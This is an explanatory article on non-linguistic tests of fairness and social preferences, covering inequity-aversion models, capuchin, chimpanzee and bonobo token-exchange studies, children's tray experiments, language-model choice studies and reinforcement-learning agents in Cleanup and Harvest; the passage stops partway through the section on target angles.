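# Measuring fairness and other-regarding preferences of AI systems with non-linguistic tests

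## Fairness preferences and tests without words

A non-linguistic test of fairness measures a subject's concern for others by what it takes, refuses, gives or sacrifices, rather than by what it says about fairness. Psychologists and economists devised such tests for animals, young children and players in laboratory games. Researchers now give versions of them to AI systems, mostly language models like those behind ChatGPT and Claude. In this work, "fairness" means how a system weighs its own outcome against someone else's. Elsewhere in AI research, the word often refers to whether an algorithm's decisions about loans or job applications disadvantage some group of people, which these tests do not measure.

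### Kinds of other-regarding preference

The tests are designed to detect an other-regarding preference, which is a tendency to choose based on what others receive as well as on one's own payoff. Economists also call it a social preference. *Social Preferences* (Fehr and Charness, 2024), a review of about three decades of experiments, defines it through a utility function, a formula that assigns higher numbers to outcomes the chooser prefers. A selfish person's utility depends only on their own payoff, while the utility of someone with an other-regarding preference also depends on the payoff of at least one other person. The other person's gain may raise or lower the chooser's utility, so several quite different dispositions fit this definition.

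*The Economics of Fairness, Reciprocity and Altruism* (Fehr and Schmidt, 2006) defines altruism as unconditional kindness, meaning that an altruist always prefers the other person to have more, whoever is ahead and whatever the other has done. Spite is the opposite, a willingness to pay to make the other poorer. Inequity aversion is conditional on who has more. An inequity-averse person will give something up to reduce the gap between their own payoff and another's, so they welcome an extra dollar for someone who has less than they do and dislike an extra dollar for someone who has more. A person may also care about the total payoff, however it is divided, or about the payoff of whoever is worst off. A reciprocal person responds to how others behave, answering kind acts with kindness and hostile acts with hostility, even when no later benefit can follow.

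With two people, we can describe most of these differences by two weights that the chooser puts on the other's payoff, one when the chooser is behind and one when the chooser is ahead.

| Preference | Weight on the other's payoff when behind | Weight on the other's payoff when ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | zero | zero |
| Altruism | positive | positive |
| Spite | negative | negative |
| Inequity aversion | negative | positive |
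| Concern for the total payoff | positive | positive, same size |
| Concern for the worst-off | zero | positive |
| Reciprocity | changes with the other's conduct | changes with the other's conduct |

A generous act by someone who is ahead is therefore weak evidence about motive, since it is consistent with five of the seven rows. Choices by someone who is behind distinguish the rows better. In one task from *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests* (Charness and Rabin, 2002), subjects chose between 400 units for each person and a division that gave them 375 and the other person 750. Half of them chose the second option, giving up 25 units so that the other person gained 350 and ended up with twice as much as they had. A person who cares about the total might make that choice, but an inequity-averse person never would.

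Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt put inequity aversion into the form that most later work uses. For two players, the model of Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999), is:

U = own payoff − α × (amount behind) − β × (amount ahead)

Only one of the two penalties applies at a time. Alpha is the penalty, in units of one's own payoff, for each unit by which the other player has more (disadvantageous inequity), and beta is the penalty for each unit by which the other player has less (advantageous inequity). Fehr and Schmidt assume that beta is no larger than alpha and lies between 0 and 1. A person with a beta of 1 would throw away a dollar just to reduce their lead over the other player, which Fehr and Schmidt consider very implausible.

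Suppose two people divide 10 dollars so that one gets 8 and the other 2, and both have an alpha of 0.5 and a beta of 0.3. The person with 2 dollars is behind by 6, so the division is worth 2 − 0.5 × 6 = −1 to them. The person with 8 dollars is ahead by 6, so it is worth 8 − 0.3 × 6 = 6.2 to them. An equal split would be worth 5 to each, and getting nothing would be worth 0 to each. The person with 8 dollars therefore dislikes being ahead but still prefers this division to an equal split, while the person with 2 dollars would rather both got nothing. The person with 2 dollars would accept the division if alpha were below one third, and the person with 8 dollars would prefer the equal split if beta were above one half.

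Those example values are close to people's averages. Fehr and Charness report a meta-analysis by Nunnari and Pozzi of 297 estimates from 41 articles, which found averages of 0.533 for alpha and 0.326 for beta. (The review prints alpha with a minus sign because it defines alpha as the weight on the other's payoff rather than as a penalty.) The averages vary considerably with the task. In experiments where one person simply divides money, alpha is 0.266 and beta 0.387, which reverses the order that the 1999 model assumes. In strategic games, where players are more likely to regard each other as opponents, alpha is 0.727 and beta 0.214. Results also vary with the population. In the samples that Fehr and Charness collect from one standard test, 7 to 12 percent of students are classified as inequity-averse, compared with 23 to 68 percent in samples from the broader population. Anyone who reports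 that an AI system is "as inequity-averse as people" therefore needs to specify the population and the game used for comparison.

### Two games and an angle

Much of the evidence comes from two games. In the dictator game, one player divides a sum and the other has no say. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes a division, and the other, the responder, either accepts it or rejects it, which leaves both with nothing. A purely selfish dictator would give nothing, and a purely selfish responder would accept any positive amount. In their 2006 chapter, Fehr and Schmidt report that most ultimatum offers lie between 40 and 50 percent of the sum, and that responders reject offers below 20 percent with a probability of 0.4 to 0.6. They also report that dictators give away 10 to 25 percent on average, and that their most common choices are half and nothing.

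Proposers give less in the dictator game, where the other player cannot refuse, so part of their generosity in the ultimatum game comes from fear of rejection. Someone who offers 45 percent in the ultimatum game may care about equality or may have correctly guessed what the other player will accept. A dictator's gift and a responder's refusal are better evidence of a concern for fairness, because each player gives up money with nothing to gain from it in that game.

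When a person or an AI system rejects a low offer in the ultimatum game, the rejection alone does not show whether the motive is inequity aversion or reciprocity. In the Fehr–Schmidt model, the responder rejects 2 dollars out of 10 because the gap of 6 hurts more than the 2 dollars help. Charness and Rabin object that a low offer is also a provocation, and that the game gives responders no way to reduce inequality except by retaliating. They ran 29 games with 467 participants to separate these motives. Few participants paid to lower another person's payoff for the sake of equality, and only a minority did so when it was free. Charness and Rabin do not claim to have refuted inequity aversion, and Fehr and Charness point to later work in which people outside economics courses gave equality more weight than economists did.

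Fair-minded players can also look selfish. Fehr and Charness describe a version of the ultimatum game with two responders, in which the proposer offers 3 percent and only one responder has to accept for the deal to go through. A responder who would reject anything under 40 percent in the ordinary game will accept this offer if she expects her rival to accept. Her preference is the same, but her refusal can no longer prevent the unequal outcome.

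Psychologists often prefer a single score to a pair of parameters. Social value orientation measures how much weight a chooser gives to another's payoff relative to its own, and the usual way to express it is as an angle. In the version by Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf (2011), in *Measuring Social Value Orientation*, a person answers six items, each a line of possible divisions. On one of them the chooser keeps any amount between 50 and 100 and the other person gets 150 minus that amount. The score is:

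angle = arctan [(average amount for the other − 50) / (average amount for oneself − 50)]

Subtracting 50 puts the corner of the angle at the centre of the range of payoffs. A chooser who always maximises the other's payoff scores 61.39 degrees, and one who always tries to be as far ahead as possible scores −16.26. Murphy and colleagues call scores above 57.15 altruistic, those from 22.45 to 57.15 prosocial, those from −12.04 to 22.45 individualistic, and anything lower competitive. Crosetto, Weisel and Winter (2019) give the example of a respondent at 22.8 degrees, just inside the prosocial range. The tangent of that angle is 0.42, so for every unit the respondent's own payoff is above the midpoint, the other's payoff is 0.42 units above it.

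The angle is a fairly dependable measure in people. When Murphy and colleagues tested 46 subjects twice, a week apart, the two sets of angles correlated at 0.915. But the angle measures only how much a person cares about the other's payoff, not what form that concern takes. A person who always equalises payoffs scores 37.48 degrees, and a person who always maximises the total can score anywhere from 37.09 to 52.91. Murphy and colleagues added nine optional items to separate these two. The score cannot identify inequity aversion without such items, which is why Fehr and Charness leave social value orientation out of their survey of preference types.

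### Choices and statements in AI systems

A language model is a neural network, in effect a very large set of adjustable numbers, which its developers train on human text. For each passage, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), and the training procedure adjusts the numbers to make the token that actually came next more probable. After many repetitions, the network can continue almost any kind of text, including moral argument and reports of economics experiments. In post-training, developers turn it into an assistant by training it further on examples of good answers and reinforcing responses that people, other models or automatic checks rate highly. A reinforcement-learning agent that plays simple games may never process a word. It acts in an environment and receives a numerical reward, and the training procedure makes the actions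 that led to reward more frequent. Post-training also uses reinforcement learning, so the two methods overlap, but a language model starts from an enormous record of human writing, while a game-playing agent typically starts from random behaviour and a reward that an experimenter has specified.

That history is the main reason to prefer choices to statements as evidence. Human text often praises sharing, so a network trained to continue such text can describe fairness fluently, whatever it would choose when dividing money. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) borrows economists' terms for the two kinds of evidence. Stated preferences are the principles a model gives in answer to general questions, and revealed preferences are the patterns in its decisions in concrete situations.

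Models' ratings of their own altruism do not always match their choices. Andric (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?*, had 24 models rate their own altruism on a questionnaire and then choose between a self-interested and an other-interested option in 17 short scenarios. The self-ratings averaged 77.5 percent of the maximum, and the models picked the other-interested option 65.6 percent of the time. This twelve-point gap calls for some caution because a rating on a seven-point scale and a share of scenarios are different units, and a different set of scenarios would have changed the second figure. The weak relationship between self-ratings and generous choices is more informative. The correlation was 0.36, which Andric could not distinguish from zero with only 24 models. The models were also choosing what to advise a friend, so the results show what a model recommends to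 others, not what it would give up itself.

The mismatch can also occur in the opposite direction. *Social Priors* (2026) used a trust game, in which a player sends part of $10 to a partner, the experimenter triples the amount, and the partner may return some of it. After training that made it more antisocial, one model scored lower than the original on a trust questionnaire but sent more money to partners with no track record. A second model, OLMo, did not show this reversal. It sent $1.10 to an unfamiliar person after antisocial training, down from $2.30 before.

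Choices in these tests depend on the test's design as well as on the model's preferences. In a pilot study, Andric offered a balanced option between the selfish and the generous one, and every model chose it every time. Their choices varied only after he removed it. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) examined the effect of such design decisions in 24 models, using 16 broad values such as truthfulness and justice instead of divisions of money. They ranked each model's values from its answers to general questions and again from its choices in concrete dilemmas. When both forced a choice, the two rankings for one large Llama model correlated at about 0.2. When the model could answer "equal" or "depends" to the general questions, the correlation rose to about 0.7. When they also allowed those answers in the dilemmas, the correlation for many models fell to zero or below,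 because so few definite choices were left. A forced choice may therefore reflect a preference or create the appearance of one where the model has little or none.

### Three senses of "non-linguistic"

A test can avoid language at three points, and an author who calls a test "non-linguistic" could mean any of them.

In a non-linguistic test, the subject responds with an act, such as handing something over, pulling a lever or picking one of two options, and does not describe or justify it. This keeps fluent talk about fairness out of the data.

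The subject receives no verbal instructions and learns what the options are by seeing them or experiencing their consequences. This matters because wording can imply a norm. The words "share", "donate" and "keep" each suggest what a decent person would do, even when the amounts are identical.

The condition of no verbal training requires that none of the dispositions the subject brings to the test came from language. A subject that meets this condition cannot be repeating what people have written about fairness or about the test.

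The capuchin monkeys that exchanged tokens for food while a partner got something better met all three conditions. A reinforcement-learning agent that has only moved around a grid and collected rewards also meets them. An economics student who marks a point on a line gives no verbal answer, but has read a page of instructions and grew up among people who talk about fairness. Young children fall between the monkeys and the student, depending on their age and how much the experimenter explains.

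A language model that chooses between option A and option B meets at most the condition of no verbal answer. Andric's scenarios ended with the instruction to answer only A or B, which prevents the model from writing a paragraph about why giving is good. But the letter is itself a text token, which the model predicts in the same way it would have predicted the paragraph, and a model that writes out its reasoning before the letter fails even this condition. The scenarios were in English, so the instructions were verbal. A designer can reduce a scenario to two pairs of numbers, but still has to tell the model in words which number in each pair is its own. No change to the test can remove the human text from which the model learned.

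## The tests developed for animals and young children

### The token-exchange test

The best-known fairness test without words is the token-exchange test, in which the subject hands back a token for a reward while a partner gets the same reward or a better one. Sarah Brosnan and Frans de Waal, primatologists at Emory University, introduced it in *Monkeys reject unequal pay* (2003). They put two brown capuchin monkeys side by side in a chamber divided by a mesh partition. The experimenter gave one monkey a small granite stone and held out an open palm. If the monkey returned the stone within 60 seconds, the experimenter gave it a piece of food from a transparent bowl, in view of both animals. Then it was the other monkey's turn. The food was either a quarter of a cucumber slice or a grape. The capuchins readily worked for cucumber when nothing better was available, but they chose the grape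 at least nine times in ten when offered both.

In preliminary tests only the females reacted to unequal rewards, and the published results come from five adult females. Each went through four conditions, always exchanging her own stone for cucumber. The conditions differed in what happened just before her turn.

| Condition | Before the subject's turn | Exchanges the subject completed |
|---|---|---|
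| Equality test | Partner exchanges a stone for cucumber | 95% |
| Inequality test | Partner exchanges a stone for a grape | 60% |
| Effort control | Partner gets a grape without doing anything | 20% |
| Food control | Experimenter puts a grape in the partner's usual place, with no partner there | 55% |

The percentages come from *Yerkes study* (Duncan, 2003), Emory's news report on the experiment. Each condition ran twice, on different days, with 25 exchanges for the subject each time. In two years of bartering, these monkeys had failed to return a stone less than 5 percent of the time, so the drop to 60 percent is large. In slightly more than half of the failures, the monkey returned the stone but would not take or eat the cucumber. In the rest, she did not return the stone.

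The food control weakens the case that the female monkeys refused cucumber because they were treated unfairly, an objection the psychologist Clive Wynne made in 2004. In this control, the grape was put in an empty compartment, so the monkey had no partner to envy. Fletcher (2008) reports that the monkeys refused on 43 percent of trials in the inequality test and were just as likely to refuse in the food control.

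Brosnan and de Waal replied that refusals changed over the 25 exchanges in ways the averages don't show, rising when a partner was eating the grapes and falling when the grapes piled up next door. Their original analysis could not confirm this because, with only five animals, the lowest p-value it could produce (the chance of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the conditions had no effect) was 0.06. They then compared the slopes of the refusal rates across trials and obtained F(2,69) = 28.71, with p below 0.001. Those degrees of freedom fit 75 data points, one for each of 25 trials in three conditions, so the calculation seems to treat trials rather than monkeys as the units. The result is good evidence that these five monkeys' behavior over time differed across conditions, but much weaker evidence about other capuchins.

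A refusal also has a different effect here than in the ultimatum game, where the proposer also loses their share. A capuchin who turns down her cucumber leaves her partner with the grape, so her refusal widens the gap, as *Inequity aversion in dogs*, a review of the canine studies, points out. The Fehr–Schmidt model therefore cannot explain her refusal. If cucumber is worth 1 to her and a grape is worth 3, accepting gives her 1 − 2α and refusing gives her 0 − 3α, so refusing is worse for any α of zero or more.

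Brosnan and de Waal concede that their monkeys could not change the division. They claim only that capuchins notice unequal treatment and react badly to it, which they regard as an evolutionary precursor of human inequity aversion. *Social and Non-social Mechanisms of Inequity Aversion in Non-human Animals* tentatively compares the monkeys' behaviour to that of people in the impunity game, a variant of the ultimatum game in which a responder who refuses an offer loses only their own share. Such a refusal cannot punish the partner, but it might still influence the person handing out the food.

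### Disappointment as a rival explanation

The monkeys may have refused the cucumber because they expected better food, regardless of what their partner received. According to the food-expectation hypothesis, an animal that sees a grape expects to get one and so rejects cucumber. According to the frustration hypothesis, the animal rejects cucumber because it has itself just eaten grapes, perhaps while serving as another animal's partner. Engelmann, Clift and colleagues (2017) proposed in *Social disappointment explains chimpanzees' behaviour in the inequity aversion task* that the animal is disappointed in the experimenter, who could have given it the better food but didn't.

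The food control removes the partner but keeps the grape, which separates envy from these explanations. If the animal refuses out of envy, it should refuse less often when nobody gets the grape. Removing the partner should make no difference if the animal refuses because it can see a better reward or because a person is withholding one.

Engelmann and colleagues tested nine chimpanzees at Leipzig Zoo and added a comparison between a human distributor and a machine. For some chimpanzees a person placed the food, and for the others tilting platforms dropped it. A chimpanzee pulled a tool out of the apparatus and saw one piece of food land on a table in front of it and another disappear into a trap. It could then reinsert the tool to reach the food on the table. The better food always went first to the other side, where a partner might or might not be sitting, and the subject always got the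 poorer food.

The chimpanzees refused to exchange in 26.1 percent of trials with the human distributor and 2.4 percent with the machine. A partner's presence did not increase refusals, and with the human distributor the chimpanzees refused more often when they were alone, the opposite of what we would expect if envy caused the refusals. The food-expectation hypothesis does not explain the results either, because the good food was equally visible in all four conditions.

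The evidence for social disappointment is incomplete, however. The chimpanzees could reject the distribution and still get food by putting the tool into a second apparatus, which always held the poorer food. Chimpanzees that were disappointed in the experimenter could have done this more often to turn down the experimenter's food, but neither the distributor nor the partner affected how often they did it. The nine animals were also split between two distributors, so a few unusual individuals could have had a large effect on the comparison. *Social disappointment and partner presence affect long-tailed macaque refusal behaviour* (Titchener, Thiriau and colleagues, 2023) found that both factors in its title influenced refusals, but did not find inequity aversion.

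### Replications and the Berkeley meta-analysis

Researchers have repeated the capuchin experiment for two decades, mostly with very small groups of animals. Braeuer, Call and Tomasello (2006), in *Are apes really inequity averse?*, added control conditions to a chimpanzee version and extended it to other great apes. The apes refused less of their food when a partner got something better. Heaney, Gray and Taylor (2017), in *Kea show no evidence of inequity aversion*, tested four kea, a New Zealand parrot, and found no effect of unequal food or unequal work. The birds did not object even when they got nothing and their partner got something.

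*No evidence for inequity aversion in non-human animals* (Ritov, Völter and colleagues, 2024) brings together most of this work, and the earlier findings it lists vary widely. Of five capuchin experiments, with 5 to 15 animals each, two found inequity aversion, two did not, and one found it only when the subject's own reward was of low value. Of six chimpanzee experiments, one found it, three did not, one found it only in males, and one found it only in females. A real preference would be unlikely to appear only in males in one study and only in females in another, but chance can easily produce such results in small samples.

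Ritov and colleagues obtained the original records for 23 of 30 eligible studies, whereas a conventional meta-analysis combines published averages. The records contained 60,430 observations of 302 animals from 18 species. In every study the animal could accept or reject what it was offered, and 20 of the 23 used token exchange. The researchers estimated how different conditions changed the odds of a refusal, while allowing species, studies and individual animals to differ. The figures below are their coefficients converted into multiples of the odds.

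| Comparison | Studies | Odds of refusal multiplied by | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner treated better, against all other conditions | 23 | 1.29 | 0.97 to 1.72 |
| Better reward on show, against no better reward on show | 23 | 1.67 | 1.11 to 2.60 |
| Better reward on show in both cases, partner treated better or not | 17 | 1.00 | 0.68 to 1.41 |

The last row applies the logic of the food control to 17 studies together. When a better reward was visible anyway, whether a partner benefited made no difference on average. Ritov and colleagues planned only the first comparison before collecting the data, so the other two are exploratory.

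These results are strong evidence against a general aversion to inequity in animals, but particular species may still have one. For capuchins alone, the last comparison includes only 30 animals from three studies, and the confidence interval for the odds ratio is 0.86 to 2.29. Treating a partner better could therefore more than double a capuchin's odds of refusing. The effect of seeing a better reward is also uncertain for capuchins and for chimpanzees when each species is analysed separately. Studies of dogs have often reported inequity aversion, but the dataset excludes them because they usually count how many commands a dog obeys. Unavailable data are a smaller concern, since only one of the seven studies that Ritov and colleagues could not obtain had a positive result.

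*Bonobos respond aversively to unequal reward distributions* (Radovanović, Lorskens and colleagues, 2025), published five months after the meta-analysis, reports results that suggest the opposite. In the first experiment, six bonobos exchanged plastic tubes for carrot or apple while a partner got the same food or a grape. Both foods were visible throughout. The researchers added data from an earlier study with the same procedure, for a total of nine bonobos and 2,027 trials. The odds of a completed exchange were 3.25 times higher when the partner got the same food.

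Radovanović and colleagues' second experiment repeated the chimpanzee study with the machine. The bonobos refused most often when the machine delivered the better food to a partner, which disappointment in a human cannot explain. But they showed no such increase when a human distributed the food, although they had reacted to a human distributor in the first experiment. The researchers say they have no plausible explanation for this. Only three bonobos worked with the machine, and the researchers had to adjust the apparatus and rerun the machine's no-partner condition. The first experiment is stronger evidence, but it had no condition without a partner, so the bonobos may have been reacting to a grape moving towards the next room.

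Results on inequity vary even within one species. *Does Knowledge of the Partner's Need Affect Food Sharing*, a 2025 study of capuchins, links part of this variation to apparently minor details of the experiment or the housing, and contrasts it with the monkeys' consistent reciprocity in food sharing.

### The prosocial choice test

In a refusal test, an animal can object only by giving up food. The prosocial choice test lets it show concern for a partner without giving up food. A chimpanzee picks one of two options, for example by pulling a tray. Both bring it the same food, but one also feeds a partner. Since the chimpanzee gives up nothing by feeding the partner, any positive weight it places on the partner's payoff should lead it to choose that option. Like other generous acts, the choice can show concern for a partner but not the form of that concern.

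A chimpanzee might also pull the generous tray because there is more food on it. Experimenters therefore repeat the choice with the partner's compartment empty, and measure concern for the partner as the difference in how often the chimpanzee pulls the generous tray.

The chimpanzee results conflict. *Chimpanzees Are Indifferent to the Welfare of Unrelated Group Members* (Silk et al., 2005) found that chimpanzees chose the generous option no more often when a partner was there to benefit than when they were alone. *Spontaneous Prosocial Choice by Chimpanzees* (Horner et al., 2011) reported a preference for the generous option in seven females, who chose between tokens of two colours instead of pulling trays of food. A chimpanzee with food directly in front of it may pay little attention to what its partner gets, so inattention could look like indifference in the tray test. Tokens reduce that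 distraction, but the animal has to learn what each colour brings to itself and to its partner. *Task Design Influences Prosociality in Captive Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)* concludes that differences in method, task demands and rewards make the conflicting findings very difficult to reconcile.

### Ultimatum games with chimpanzees

In the ultimatum game, unlike in token exchange, a refusal also denies the partner a reward. *Chimpanzees Are Rational Maximizers in an Ultimatum Game* (Jensen, Call and Tomasello, 2007) used a version without words. The proposer chose between two trays, each with a fixed division of ten raisins, and pulled the chosen tray halfway. The responder could then pull it the rest of the way, so that both could eat, or leave it, and neither could. One tray always held eight raisins for the proposer and two for the responder. The other might hold five each, or a division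 that was better or worse for the responder.

The chimpanzee responders accepted almost any offer above zero. Unlike people, they did not object more to an eight–two division when the proposer could have chosen five–five. Proposers generally chose what was best for themselves. Since the responders accepted two raisins out of ten, their alpha in the Fehr–Schmidt model would be below one third, and quite possibly zero.

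Proctor, Williamson and colleagues reported more human-like behaviour in *Chimpanzees Play the Ultimatum Game* (2013). The proposer chose between a token for an equal division of food and a token for a division that favoured the proposer. Chimpanzees mostly chose the equal token when the partner had to pass it to the experimenter before either got any food, and the selfish token when the partner was passive. Young children behaved similarly.

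The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest, because Proctor and colleagues' responders never refused an offer either. The studies conflict over proposers, whose generosity towards a partner who could refuse may, as in people, come partly from fear of rejection. *Task Design Influences Prosociality in Captive Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)* describes an experiment relevant to responders, in which captive chimpanzees used an apparatus to discard food that was out of their reach, but did so no more often when another animal was eating it.

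Ulber, Hamann and Tomasello (2016), in *Young children, but not chimpanzees, are averse to disadvantageous and advantageous inequities*, gave children and chimpanzees a similar task. The children objected to getting less than a partner and gave something up when they got more, but did neither when there was no partner. According to Ulber and colleagues, their nine chimpanzees tried to get as much as possible for themselves, with or without a partner.

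### The children's apparatus

Most of the developmental evidence comes from an apparatus that Peter Blake and Katherine McAuliffe introduced in 2011. McAuliffe, Blake and colleagues describe it in detail in *Social Influences on Inequity Aversion in Children* (2013). Two children who do not know each other sit face to face across a pair of trays. One child, the decider, has two handles, and the other, the partner, can only watch. The experimenter puts sweets on the partner's tray and then on the decider's. The green handle tips the trays outwards, so that each child's sweets fall into that child's bowl. The red handle tips them inwards, so that the sweets fall into a middle bowl that neither child may empty.

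If the decider refuses the division, neither child gets anything, as in the ultimatum game. But here the experimenter proposes the division, so the decider has no reason to punish the other child for a mean offer. The design also tests inequality in both directions. Some deciders are offered one sweet for themselves and four for their partner, and others are offered four for themselves and one for their partner.

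McAuliffe and colleagues tested 124 pairs in public parks around Boston, with deciders aged 4 to 9. Each decider saw six equal and six unequal divisions of sweets. Children of all ages tended to refuse one sweet for themselves and four for their partner, and older children did so more often. Younger children almost always accepted four for themselves and one for their partner, while 8- and 9-year-olds refused this more often than they refused equal shares. The experimenter chose half of the divisions and a shuffled deck of cards determined the rest, but this made no difference to the children's decisions. The children were therefore probably not refusing in order to get a better offer from the adult, which is a real possibility for the capuchins.

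Another 201 children played alone, and the experimenter explained that the sweets on the far tray would go back into the bag. Many of these children still refused one sweet when four lay on the other tray, so part of the reaction is non-social disappointment, which also complicates the animal work. Children in every age group refused more often with a partner, though. No age group playing alone refused four sweets against one more often than equal shares, so refusing the larger share is better evidence of concern about another person. In the four-against-one condition, children playing alone refused an average of 0.66 or 1.4 out of six equal shares, depending on which block came first. Handling errors and curiosity about the red handle could account for that many refusals, so we need to subtract the rate for equal shares before interpreting a refusal rate.

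The Fehr–Schmidt model fits only half of these results. A child who refuses one against four gives up 1 − 3α and gets zero, so refusing is better if α is above one third, an ordinary value. A child who refuses four against one gives up 4 − 3β, so refusing is better only if β is above four thirds, which exceeds the model's limit of 1. Perhaps the fourth sweet is worth less to a child than the first, or the child wants to look fair to a partner sitting opposite, a motive the model has no term for. Spite could also explain refusals of one against four, since the partner loses four sweets and the decider only one, but it cannot explain refusals of four against one. *Inequity aversion in dogs* cites later work by McAuliffe, Blake and Warneken as evidence for the spite explanation.

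The age at which children refuse an advantage depends on the task, perhaps because tasks differ in how much children must give up. In *No Signs of Inclusive Fitness or Reciprocal Altruism in Advantageous Inequity Aversion*, Antfolk, Marklund and colleagues (2023) let 120 Finnish children aged 4 to 8 keep a spare item or throw it away, and children threw it away from the age of 5. Giving up one extra item is a smaller sacrifice than giving up four sweets, and in the model it requires a beta above 1 rather than above 4/3.

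In *The Ontogeny of Fairness in Seven Societies* (2015), Blake, McAuliffe and colleagues used the apparatus of handles and sweets to test 866 pairs of children aged 4 to 15 in Canada, India, Mexico, Peru, Senegal, Uganda and the United States. Children in all seven societies refused a smaller share than their partner's, though they began to do so at different ages. Only older children in Canada, Uganda and the United States refused a larger share. Because refusing a larger share varies with culture, it cannot serve as a universal human benchmark for an AI system.

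### Controls for a borrowed test

Researchers who adapt one of these designs for a new subject, such as a parrot or a language model, face the same problems that animal researchers spent twenty years finding. The most important control is a version without a partner, in which the better reward stays visible but goes to nobody. The difference in behavior between the two versions is the evidence for a social preference. Even this comparison can mislead, because a partner changes more than the fairness of the situation. Engelmann and colleagues suggest that chimpanzees refused less with a partner present because seeing another animal eat made them compete for food. If so, competition could hide some aversion to inequity.

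Both animals also have to do the same amount of work. Capuchins completed 60 percent of exchanges when their partner had to work for a grape, but only 20 percent when the partner got the grape without working. If effort and reward both vary, an experimenter cannot tell which one the subject is reacting to. In the studies that Ritov and colleagues collected, Goffin's cockatoos reacted to unequal effort but not to unequal food, and one group of long-tailed macaques reacted to unequal food only when the task took moderate effort. Some researchers think that animals react to inequity only when they have to perform a task. Ritov and colleagues could not test this, because only one of the studies they collected included both equal and unequal conditions without a task.

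The subject also has to understand how its actions affect both itself and the other party. McAuliffe and colleagues gave each child practice trials in which both the child and the partner got a sweet, only the partner did, or only the child did. They asked children who had accepted every offer to try the red handle. They also asked whether anybody knew what the next card would be. About a fifth of the children did not answer correctly at first, but the results held when these children were excluded. Experimenters cannot question a chimpanzee, but they can open the door to the partner's side and see whether the chimpanzee chooses the tray that puts food there.

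Finally, the subject has to want the reward. Brosnan and de Waal established that their capuchins would work for cucumber but preferred grapes, so a monkey that refused cucumber gave up something it wanted, and one that received cucumber while its partner received a grape got the worse reward. A child who dislikes sweets can refuse an unequal share without giving up anything they want, and the experimenter would mistake this for a sacrifice made on principle. *Reward type influences adults' rejections of inequality* reports that adults given a task designed for children also refused at different rates depending on the reward.

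## Learning agents that have no language

Researchers who test a reinforcement-learning agent do not have to check that it wants the reward, because the reward is a number they define. Only AI agents that learn entirely by moving around a simulated grid can meet all three conditions for a test without words. In most of this research, however, the designers built concern for others into the reward, which limits what researchers can learn from a later test.

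### Cleaning a river, harvesting an orchard

Most of these agents play sequential social dilemmas, games in which behaviour that benefits each player in the short run leaves the whole group worse off later. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) introduced these games in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* as an alternative to games like the Prisoner's Dilemma, where a player cooperates or defects in a single move. In the newer games, cooperation is a property of the agent's policy, the learned rule that determines how it acts in each situation, rather than of a single action such as a step to the left on a grid. An experimenter therefore has to watch many steps before judging whether an agent is cooperating.

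In the game Cleanup, each of five agents earns 1 point for every apple it eats from a field. Apples grow only while a separate body of water is clean enough, and waste keeps building up in it. An agent that leaves the field to clean the water earns nothing for the work, and the other agents can eat the apples that result. Each episode begins with too much waste for apples to grow, so no agent can score until some of it is cleaned up. Agents can also fire a beam that takes 1 point from the agent that fires it and 50 from the agent it hits.

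A second game, Harvest, requires restraint instead of work. An apple grows back faster when more uneaten apples are nearby, and never grows back when there are none. An agent that eats the last apple in a patch gains a point and destroys the patch for everyone.

### Penalties for being behind and ahead

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, added the two Fehr–Schmidt penalties to the reward of agents in both games. The original model compares payoffs from a single decision. In Cleanup, one agent may eat at step 200 and another at step 230, and a comparison at any single step would make whichever had just eaten look rich. Each agent therefore has a smoothed reward trace, a running total that rises with every apple and fades in between:

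trace now = γλ × previous trace + reward now

Here γ is the discount factor, which makes distant rewards count for less than immediate ones, and λ is a second setting that controls how quickly the trace fades. Every agent can observe every other agent's trace. At each step, the reward used for training is:

own reward − α × (average amount behind) − β × (average amount ahead)

The amounts are differences between traces, averaged over all the other agents. Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with an alpha of 5 and a beta of 0.05. With those values, if one of five agents has a trace of 3 and the rest have traces of 1, the leader is ahead by an average of 2 and loses 0.05 × 2 = 0.1 points at that step. Each of the others is 2 behind the leader and level with the other three, so it is behind by an average of 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5 and loses 5 × 0.5 = 2.5 points.

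These values are not comparable with the averages for people, because the penalty recurs at every step until the gap has faded. If the trace shrinks by 5 percent per step, an agent that eats one apple while nobody else eats is ahead by 1, then 0.95, then 0.9025 and so on, and these gaps add up to 20. With a beta of 0.05, the penalties total 20 × 0.05 = 1 point, the entire value of the apple.

Ordinary agents failed to cooperate in either game, and each penalty worked best in a different one. In Cleanup, groups in which all five agents had the penalty for being ahead divided the work, with two agents doing most of the cleaning. The penalty for being behind did not help there. In Harvest, the penalty for being behind worked much better, and one agent with it was enough in a group of five. That agent fined others that overharvested, which preserved the orchard, but the group lost a large part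 of its score to the fines.

Hughes and colleagues also found that the benefit disappeared when they delayed the penalties. They conclude that the penalties worked largely as an early warning. An agent has trouble learning that eating an apple now means fewer apples hundreds of steps later, and an immediate penalty makes this easier to learn. Some of the extra cooperation may therefore come from agents learning their own long-term interest faster.

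A supplementary experiment by Hughes and colleagues is closer to the tests for animals and children. Two agents were in separate rooms and could affect each other only by pressing a button. In "Dictate apples", one agent had all the apples and could send its uneaten ones to the other. In "Give apples", the agent with more could add apples to the other room without reducing its own supply, much like a chimpanzee in the prosocial choice test. In "Take apples", the agent with fewer could remove the other's remaining apples but gained nothing by doing so. Agents trained only on their own score never pressed the button. Agents with the penalty for being ahead pressed it to give, even when that reduced their own supply, and agents with the penalty for being behind pressed it to take. The test distinguished these preferences well, but the researchers had built each preference into the agent's reward.

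### A target angle

McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, used social value orientation instead. They measure how rewards are divided by an angle, and give each agent a target for it:

angle = arctan (average reward of the others / own reward)

reward used for training = own reward − w × |target angle − angle|

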